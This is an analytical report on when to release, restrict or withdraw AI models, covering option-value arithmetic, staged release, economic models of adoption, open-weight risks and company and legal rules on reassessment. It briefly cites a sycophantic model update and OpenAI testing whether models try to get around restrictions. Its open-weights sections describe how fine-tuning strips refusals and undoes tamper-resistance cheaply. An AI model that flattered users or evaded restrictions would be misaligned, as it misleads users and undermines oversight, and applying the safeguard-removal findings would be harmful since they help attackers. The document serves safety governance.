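If nobody can withdraw the model, the second period is worth the same as the first, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2.

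The developer could instead hold the model back for the first period while tests establish whether it is safe, then release it only if it is. The expected value of waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A developer that looked only at averages would release the model even if it could never withdraw it, since each period of use is worth 1 on average. This is the mistake Henry described. Waiting gives up that 1 in the first period but avoids a 10 percent chance of a net loss of 80 in the second, so the quasi-option value is 8. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes such a sacrifice as a premium for flexibility, and in this example the sacrifice is well worth making.

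Most real releases fall between certain withdrawal and none. Let *r* be the probability that bad evidence leads to withdrawal. With probability 1 − *r*, a dangerous model stays in use and causes the net loss of 80. Since the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is 0.1 × 80 × (1 − *r*), and release is worth

10 − 8(1 − *r*)

This is more than 9, the value of waiting, only if *r* exceeds 0.875. Revenue, competition and probably sunk costs lower *r*, and publishing the weights makes it practically zero.

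A slow withdrawal has the same effect as an uncertain one. If the developer always withdraws a dangerous model, but only halfway through the second period, release is worth 6, as it would be with *r* = 0.5. To do better than waiting, the developer has to withdraw it within the first eighth of that period, or about six and a half weeks if a period is a year. OpenAI moved users back from the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but the FDA needed almost four years to remove Makena after its second trial failed.

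The figure of 0.875 is not a general standard, because it depends heavily on the numbers. If the benefit were 12 per period instead of 10, the first period would be worth 3, and *r* would have to exceed only about 0.62. In general, if *p* is the chance of danger, *b* the benefit and *d* the harm, release beats waiting when

*b* − *pd* > *p*(*d* − *b*)(1 − *r*)

The left side is what the first period of use is worth, and the right side is the expected cost of failing to withdraw.

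### Starting with a tenth of the users

The developer could also give the model to 10 percent of its users in the first period, and expand only if it finds that the model is safe. Suppose that benefit and harm are both proportional to the number of users, and that the small release is enough to reveal the truth. The first period is then worth 0.1. If the model is safe, the developer releases it to everyone, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the model is dangerous and the developer fails to withdraw it, only a tenth of users still have it, so the expected cost is 0.8(1 − *r*) instead of 8(1 − *r*). The total is

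9.1 − 0.8(1 − *r*)

| Choice | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.875 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Release to a tenth, then expand if safe | 9.1 | 9 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Wait, and tests reveal the truth | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and tests reveal nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If tests can reveal the truth, the small release is never the best choice in the table. A developer that knew *r* would release to everyone when *r* was above 0.875 and wait when it was below. But no developer knows its own *r* with much confidence, and a small release reduces the loss from a wrong guess. If a developer expects to withdraw a dangerous model but then doesn't, it loses 8 after a full release and 0.8 after a small one.

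This works because doing nothing leaves the model with few users. The developer has to act to expand access, which it has strong commercial reasons to do, whereas after a full release it would have to act against its own interests to restrict access. The danger is that it expands without waiting for the finding. If it expanded whatever the evidence, the total would be 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, worse than an irreversible release to everyone at the start.

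### When only use reveals the danger

The last row of the table covers the case where the developer learns nothing by waiting. After a period of delay, it releases the model for one period at an average value of 1.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose they catch a dangerous model with probability *q* and never fail a safe one. Waiting is then worth 9 − 8(1 − *q*), and releasing the model to everyone is better when *r* is greater than *q* − 0.125. If tests would catch 60 percent of dangerous models, *r* only has to exceed 0.475. Even if the developer would never withdraw the model, releasing it to a tenth of users is worth 8.3, which is better than waiting unless the tests would catch more than about 91 percent of dangerous models. Given how much tests miss, this is a good argument for staged release, as long as a tenth of users is enough to reveal the danger.

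Fisher and Hanemann raised this question about land. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, so learning requires some development. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the forest were more common, and said that in cases like the oil, the answer depends on how much development it takes to learn. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

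*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models AI adoption over two periods. A planner chooses the share of possible uses, *x*, that adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability *x*, so wider use makes discovery more likely. When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI fully or not at all. With a benefit of 10 and harm of 90, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 20 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 11 percent. A release that is expected to do more harm than good in its first period can therefore still be worthwhile because of what the planner learns from it.

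When adoption is irreversible, a planner who is already inclined to adopt AI should slow down, while a more pessimistic one may want to try a little. With a 10 percent chance of danger, releasing to a share *x* and then expanding if nothing goes wrong is worth

1 + *x* + 8*x*(1 − *x*)

The 1 is the value of waiting and then releasing blindly. The first-period use adds *x*. The last term is the harm that discovery prevents, which requires both that enough people use the model for the danger to appear and that some people do not yet have it. The total is highest, at about 3.5, when *x* is 56 percent. (Two formulas in Gans's 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so the 20 and 56 percent come from working through its assumptions directly.)

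Under Gans's assumption, a developer learns very little from a small release. If it released the model to a tenth of users, it would discover an existing danger only one time in ten. If nothing went wrong, the chance of danger would fall only from 10 to 9.1 percent, which is a poor reason to expand. Even if withdrawal were certain, the staged release would be worth 1.9 instead of 9.1.

For accidents, Gans's assumption seems too pessimistic. If a tenth of users ran 500,000 sessions a day, a fault that occurs once in a million sessions would appear every two days, on average. A month of use by that tenth would reveal it almost as surely as a month of use by everyone. Limited release reveals less about deliberate misuse, because a perfect record among vetted companies is weak evidence of what criminals would do. A developer should therefore expand access based on evidence about the particular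 danger it is worried about, such as the results of hired attackers' attempts to misuse the model, and not merely because some months have passed without incident.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments rather than a pause, so that harms appear while it is still possible to limit them.

### Starting with the safest uses

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Gans, largely because they assume that society learns with time, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The harm increases with the technology's capability and varies between sectors.

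The best policy is to adopt a new technology first in the sectors where it could do the least harm, and to speed up as time passes without a disaster. One illustration assumes a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the new technology improves faster, because it can do more harm and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come.

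These timescales don't show when to release a single AI model. They are long because learning in the illustration is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen only from 20 to about 8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

The order of adoption matters more for a deployment gate. Suppose the model's uses in the example range evenly from harmless to very harmful. The safest tenth of uses brings a tenth of the benefit but only a hundredth of the harm, which is 0.9 rather than the 9 that a tenth of the harm would be. Releasing the model for those uses is worth 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 in the first period and about 9.9 in total, even if the developer can never withdraw it. This is better than waiting, even when tests would reveal the truth. In practice, a developer might allow translation and writing first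 and keep hacking functions for vetted users. But some dangerous uses look like safe ones, since a model that repairs software also has to find its flaws.

Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. If the developer in the example bore a third of the harm, each period of use would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 to it, so it would prefer an irreversible release, worth 14, to waiting, worth 9. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-harm sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and keeps it out of the others until it seems safe enough.

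Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) add in *Robust Technology Regulation* that a tax alone can fail badly when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the developer may become just confident enough to continue when society would prefer it to stop. In the example, a developer that bears half the harm would continue as long as the chance of danger was below 22 percent, whereas society's limit is 11 percent. A firm cap on development prevents this, and the regulator can raise the cap as its evidence improves.

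Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the argument to technologies that people learn about both by using them and by waiting. The regulator limits how far the technology can spread by each date and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns privately. If the developer is keener to expand than society is, it will go slower than the limit only for good reason, and this does society no harm on average. They assume that nobody can reverse the technology's spread, so their case for gradual release does not depend on being able to withdraw it.

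### When there may be no second period

These calculations all assume that society survives the first period able to use what it has learned. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a single harm of 1,000 before anyone could react. A value of *r* close to 1 would not help, because withdrawal would come after the harm. Even with certain withdrawal, release to everyone would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 + 9 = −81, compared with 9 for waiting.

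Whether a small release helps depends on how the harm arises. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, releasing to a tenth of them is worth 1 − 10 + 9 = 0. If one user could cause all the harm, the small release is worth 1 − 100 + 9 = −90, which is worse than releasing to everyone because the risk is the same and the benefit is smaller. In that case, the developer has to reduce the risk before anyone gets the model and choose the first users for their trustworthiness, which is much safer than choosing the same number at random.

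Waiting also has to produce something useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as AI becomes more capable. More capable AI may also make safety research more productive, so doing some of it later can be better, though this leaves earlier systems less protected. Doing the research first is best if it is equally productive throughout and its results remain valid.

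### Lives lost to delay, and rivals

Delay can also lead to deaths if a model would help doctors find treatments or engineers prevent accidents. The benefit of release should include preventing these deaths. If the benefit in the example were more than about 16.4 per period, even an irreversible release would be better than waiting for perfect tests.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone alive will otherwise die of something. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds this position abhorrent, and at 58 sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65. Bostrom's analysis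 also leaves out the interests of future generations, and he acknowledges that other important factors would have to be considered. His conclusion still allows a role for deployment gates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A rival can also take the lead while a careful developer waits. If the developer loses half its second-period benefit by waiting, waiting is worth 4.5 to it instead of 9, and it will prefer to release whenever *r* is above about 0.31. Much of the lost benefit goes to the rival's customers, so it is not a loss to society unless the rival's model is more dangerous.

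Rivals also affect how much good a delay does. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get similar help elsewhere. In the paper's baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After a year without a release, about 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have found a substitute, so a release would then help defenders more than skilled attackers. But casual attackers, who have almost no other source, would gain the most. The rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends strongly on assumptions like these.

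He also considers giving defenders the model first. The head start helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With his rate for attackers and a six-month head start, the chance that defenders manage this is about 74 percent if they need three months on average, and 32 percent if they need a year. A developer planning such a release should check how quickly the chosen defenders can act.

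Competition can make every developer ignore a risk that all of them share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that if a catastrophe would hurt all competitors equally, whoever caused it, that harm doesn't affect when each one decides to deploy.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two such rivals could stop. Each firm profits from having better technology than the other, but advancing it risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both will stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows the other will notice and then prefer to stop too. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, it can be rational for both to continue forever, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. The risk in the model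 comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the result applies more to the gate on further training than to the gate on release. A developer that pauses training should make the pause public and easy to verify, because its rivals can't respond to a pause they don't know about.

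## What changes when others can retrain the model after release?

Outsiders can retrain a model through a service its developer runs or, if the developer has published the weights, on their own computers. The developer can monitor and stop retraining on its own service, but has no control over what people do with downloaded copies. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what other people could turn the model into.

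### From a fine-tuning service to open weights

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, the developer trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version online. The developer can check the examples, test the new version before switching it on, filter its answers, and shut it down if something goes wrong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, such as its training to refuse, but controls on the surrounding service can survive.

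Harmless training examples can also make a model unsafe. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a safeguard meant to suppress dangerous biology knowledge. A customer can therefore end up with an unsafe model by accident, so the developer needs to test the retrained model as well as check the training examples.

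A gate for an online service covers the model together with its filters, monitoring and customer checks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards, so a gate for open weights can be based only on properties of the model itself that are hard to change by retraining. Refusals are easy to change this way, so a model's refusing 99 percent of dangerous requests on the day of release is a good sign for an online service but almost irrelevant for open weights.

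### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers simulated an attacker by retraining the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

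They then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, to see whether the retrained model came near that threshold. They also compared it with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

In biology, retraining raised the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

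Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability, and it still scored below o3 on every test. No model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release would add only a small risk.

This is a much better basis for the decision than a refusal rate, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI's training data was small and incomplete and its tools were basic, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so a determined attacker might do better. That matters most for the comparison with the threshold. The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

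The test also used 2025 methods, but people will be able to apply later methods to the weights. Many of the model's failures at hacking came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. Better agent software can correct these faults without retraining. The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest hacking challenges to solve 75 percent of them. Needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not someone searching published code for flaws. Since a developer can't revise its decision later, it should use the widest safety margin that Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest, a factor of 20 in training compute.

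Another problem with comparing a model to existing open models is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the threshold is 20 solved hacking tasks out of 40, the best open model solves ten, and every developer regards two more as negligible. After five such releases, an open model solves 20, though no single release added more than two. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk. A fixed baseline helps, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI's current biology threshold uses.

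### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would worry less about retraining if they could make models hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One approach is to train a finished model to resist such retraining. In circuit breaking, for example, the developer trains the model so that dangerous topics, but not others, disrupt its internal activity.

O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. The protections probably fail because the protective training hides knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back.

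A few hundred steps is very little work. O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of about 10,000 steps, and each attack took roughly 17 hours on two graphics processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, an attack costs about $100. They also note that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, more than 8 percent of the total. A looser filter used a second program to read the flagged documents in the last part of the training data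 and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge but much worse on questions about biology related to weapons, where they did no better than chance in one question format. They also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the earlier methods.

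Good training material then becomes the attacker's main expense. The attacks used a research collection of about 24,000 documents, which cost more than $200,000 to build along with its tests. Finding and checking truly dangerous material might be even harder. The expense and difficulty would stop most amateurs, but probably not a government.

Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing knowledge when using the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining retraining with supplied passages defeated every defence in the study. The tests used multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge, so they show little about whether a much larger model could work out dangerous methods for itself.

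The effect of filtering training data depends on what the developer removes. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that the halving made no noticeable difference to the model's ability in biology.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent. Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

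The cuts probably had such a modest effect for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. Maier (2026) says in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot kept the general coding tasks in training, which is understandable for a model it sells to programmers. Filtering is more promising for biology, where a dangerous project may depend on specialised facts that few other users need.

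A gate for open weights should also rely more on the 90.5 percent than on the 81 percent, because Moonshot has shown what the model can do when its training includes the missing material, and others could try to add that material back by retraining the model.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting how it works. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations pose a systemic risk, and their providers have further duties. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit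 is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The modifier's documentation generally has to cover only the changes.

This spares the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, such as a hospital that trains one on its own discharge letters. But computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, which is at most about 0.06 percent of the original computing power. They would have needed about 600 times as much to reach the EU's limit. Ansari also cites research that lists fine-tuning as a way to get a highly capable model while staying below thresholds based on computing power.

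A rule based on purpose would catch more of the dangerous cases. It could require anyone who trains a model specifically for hacking or virology to test it before publishing it, however little computing power they used. But a criminal gang that retrains a model in private will not follow even that rule or send documentation to EU regulators, so most of the responsibility has to rest with whoever decides to publish the original weights.

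### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that other researchers could examine how filtering changes them. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Nobody can recall its copy, so it also can't lose access overnight, as the users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. But it is also dangerous that nobody can recall an attacker's copy.

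Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom commercial services neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. These are good reasons to keep open models legal and easy to adapt, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable hacking models, because diagnosing cassava disease doesn't require one.

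The argument from defence does apply to hacking models. Maier reports Moonshot's view that open access helps people check old software that rarely gets a security review. A volunteer who maintains such software may not qualify for vetted access to a closed model like Mythos 5. But attackers can use the same model to search the same software, and a volunteer may take months to fix the flaws it finds.

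### What a delay could achieve

Open models trail closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag in hacking seems somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model.

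This lag limits what a developer achieves by restricting a closed model. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the restriction kept this level of ability from the general public for about five months. AISI sees the lag as advance notice of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

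The developer of an open model can add to that notice by offering the model as an online service first and publishing the weights later. If it waits six months and the service handles five million sessions a day, it will have records of 900 million sessions. If a particular failure never appears in those records, and monitoring would have caught it, then by the rule of three it probably occurs less than once in 300 million sessions. The developer could also repeat its hacking tests with larger budgets, pay outside teams to attempt their own worst-case retraining, and learn from what customers build with its fine-tuning service. Meanwhile, defenders could use the online version to find and repair flaws.

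Moonshot allowed much less time. It put K3.1 Pro online on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, at most 12 days later. AISI published its comparison of the model with Mythos 5 on 8 December, which was too late for Moonshot to use in deciding whether to release the weights, although a two-month delay would have been long enough.

Waiting delays access for people who need to run the model privately, and it may achieve little if a rival publishes something similar in the meantime. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test, higher than K3.1 Pro. But every open developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody waits. If they agreed on a minimum period of online use before publication, only for models near a capability threshold, each could wait without losing users to the others.

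## What do company policies and laws require when evidence arrives after release?

Company policies and laws usually require a new assessment when a developer changes a model. They are much less clear about what should happen when an unchanged model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. None of them sets an expiry date on permission to deploy a model. The EU comes closest, because it expects developers to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

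### The rules side by side

Google last updated its framework in April 2026, and Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the same month. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, added in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (OpenAI, 2026). A discovery that a model could help someone kill 200 people would therefore matter under the second framework but might not under the first.

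The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in the EU. The companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined in July 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

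| Text | What triggers a new assessment or report | By when | Who decides | What has to follow | Does permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A new version is much more capable, and this could undermine the earlier case for release | Before a new model's first release; no date afterwards | An unnamed "governance function" | Safeguards, plus a safety case at the higher thresholds | No |
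| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new or changed deployment might cross a threshold, or safeguards seem to be failing | Before the deployment; no date for failing safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Adequate safeguards before release, or a review of existing ones | No |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Something undermines the case for accepting the risk | No date, but a check every six months | OpenAI | A new risk assessment and an updated report | No |
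| Anthropic | The regular reporting cycle | Every three to six months | Anthropic's leadership | A published risk report | No |
| Meta | A change materially alters the earlier risk assessment | "Promptly" | Two named officers | An updated report | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Something undermines the case for accepting the risk, including better tests | A reasonable time; every six months for the most capable models | The company, though the Commission can intervene | An updated report, and restriction or withdrawal if necessary | No |
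| California | A new or substantially modified model, or a serious incident | At release; 15 days for most incidents | The company | A published report, or a report to the state | No |
| New York (from 2027) | A serious incident | 72 hours | The company | A report to the state | No |

### A better test of an unchanged model

The invented model from earlier solved nine of 40 hacking tasks before its release in March. In July, with a better prompt, it solved 26, which is above the threshold of 20. The model itself has not changed, and no one has been hurt.

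If the developer were Google, its rule on reassessment would not clearly apply, because the rule covers later versions of a model. Google also monitors released models and says that its risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated" as a result. It would very likely act on a score of 26, but its framework sets no deadline for doing so.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast track for cases in which a change in the company's understanding of a model's safety calls for an urgent response. The July result fits that description well, but using the fast track is optional. OpenAI also promises to follow improvements in elicitation and to reassess its tests as needed, but reassessing a test is different from rerunning it on every model already released.

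OpenAI makes a firmer commitment in its governance framework. For models subject to EU law, it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. A score of 26 would clearly undermine a case that depended on a score of nine. But OpenAI's examples of reasons to update are further training, riskier uses and serious incidents, whereas the EU Code also lists improvements in testing methods.

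The six-monthly check has the same gap. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. In the July case, only people's knowledge of those capabilities has changed. A company that wanted to avoid the work could claim that the exception covers this case, although the separate duty to respond to new evidence would still apply.

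Meta would have to update its report promptly, because the new score materially alters the earlier assessment. Anthropic could wait for its next risk report, which might be six months away. The California and New York laws would not require an incident report, since they generally treat an event as an incident only after serious harm or a dangerous loss of control.

### Updates and new tools

The rules work better when the developer itself changes the model. Google compares a new version with the last fully assessed version, not the one just before it, so small improvements can't add up unnoticed as they could with successive open models.

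Google makes this comparison after further training, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general tests. It may add quick tests for dangerous capabilities. If it relied on the general scores alone, it could miss a version that had improved only at virology.

OpenAI may also require a new assessment when it lets customers fine-tune a model, releases the model's weights or adds significant new features. But it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions it fine-tunes from a model below the "High" threshold, unless it has reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. Meta similarly presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after minor fine-tuning or the addition of minor tools. These presumptions avoid a lot of unnecessary testing, but they depend on the developer recognising which changes are minor, and a little fine-tuning on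 the right material can make a large difference.

Customers can also combine a model with tools that its developer has never seen. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the software and amounts of computing power that people will probably use. After release, a developer would have to learn about unexpected combinations through monitoring. The frameworks set no schedule for repeating the tests with new tools.

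### Who decides, and what has to follow?

In every company framework, people who work for the company that released the model decide whether new evidence matters. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a decision by delaying it, and the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. Meta publicly names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the responsible officers. Google doesn't say publicly which part of the company decides.

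None of the company frameworks requires someone new to decide whether to reverse a release when evidence against it emerges. The experiments on failing products suggest that this is a weakness, because people who made the original decision are slower to reverse it.

OpenAI has recently connected its gates more closely. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves. Before public release, OpenAI re-examines the alerts the model set off during staff use.

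Warning signs that appear while staff use the model have to count in the decision on public release. But there is no later review for evidence that arrives after that release. OpenAI then relies on AI agents and human investigators to look for signs of misuse across many accounts. It promises to investigate any safeguard failure, even if the failure caused no harm.

The strictest new rules apply before release. OpenAI wants safety documents for frontier training runs, though it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It also required Astra to pass an alignment test before more of its staff could use the model, and it pledged to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. These changes make sense after the Hugging Face breach, which involved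 a model never meant for release. They do less for a model with millions of users, and OpenAI's two frameworks set no time limit for deciding whether to withdraw such a model.

Meta has a useful rule for when evidence is incomplete. It gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and delays the planned deployment until harder tests are finished. The delay doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous. But the rule is written for planned deployments. If a model reached 75 percent only after release, because somebody found a better way to test it, Meta would have to update its report, but the framework doesn't clearly require Meta to suspend the model during the harder tests.

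Meta has also loosened its requirements for models it rates "Critical", the highest rating. The earlier framework required the company to stop development. The current one allows development to continue if the risks are within acceptable levels, and allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

The EU Code is clearer about consequences. A company that finds a model's risks are no longer acceptable must take appropriate measures before it continues, including restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. The company makes this judgement first, but under the AI Act the Commission can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The California and New York laws contain no comparable power.

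### When a rival has released something similar

A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because people can already get the same help elsewhere. Google can consider this when it judges a model's safeguards and the security of its weights. For example, it may accept security that matches what others apply to similar models, even if this is below the level it normally recommends.

OpenAI sets more conditions before it will lower its requirements in response to a rival. It must announce the change, check that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is valuable because, if two developers both followed it, neither could lower its safeguards to the other's level.

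But OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are good enough, where none of these conditions apply. So it could in principle reach a similar result without announcing a change.

Meta has no explicit clause of this kind, but it can rate a model "Critical" if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. That is harder to show if a rival's model could do much the same.

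The argument behind these clauses is often correct, and heavy restrictions that attackers could avoid by switching models would be wasteful. But the argument becomes dangerous when new evidence shows that several public models are riskier than anyone thought. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, and 80 percent of either model's attackers would switch to the other if they lost access. A developer that withdrew its model alone would prevent only a fifth of the harm done with it, so each could reasonably say that withdrawal would achieve little. If both developers withdrew their models, they would prevent all the harm done with either one.

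If a rival instead improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, a company's own model adds more risk than before. Google would take this into account in its next assessment, but a rival's improvement does not clearly trigger one. Under the EU Code, a company must record the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its case for accepting the risk, and update its report if one occurs. This would cover a rival's withdrawal if the company had listed it.

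### What do companies have to report?

The laws set much firmer deadlines for reporting harm than for reconsidering a model. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

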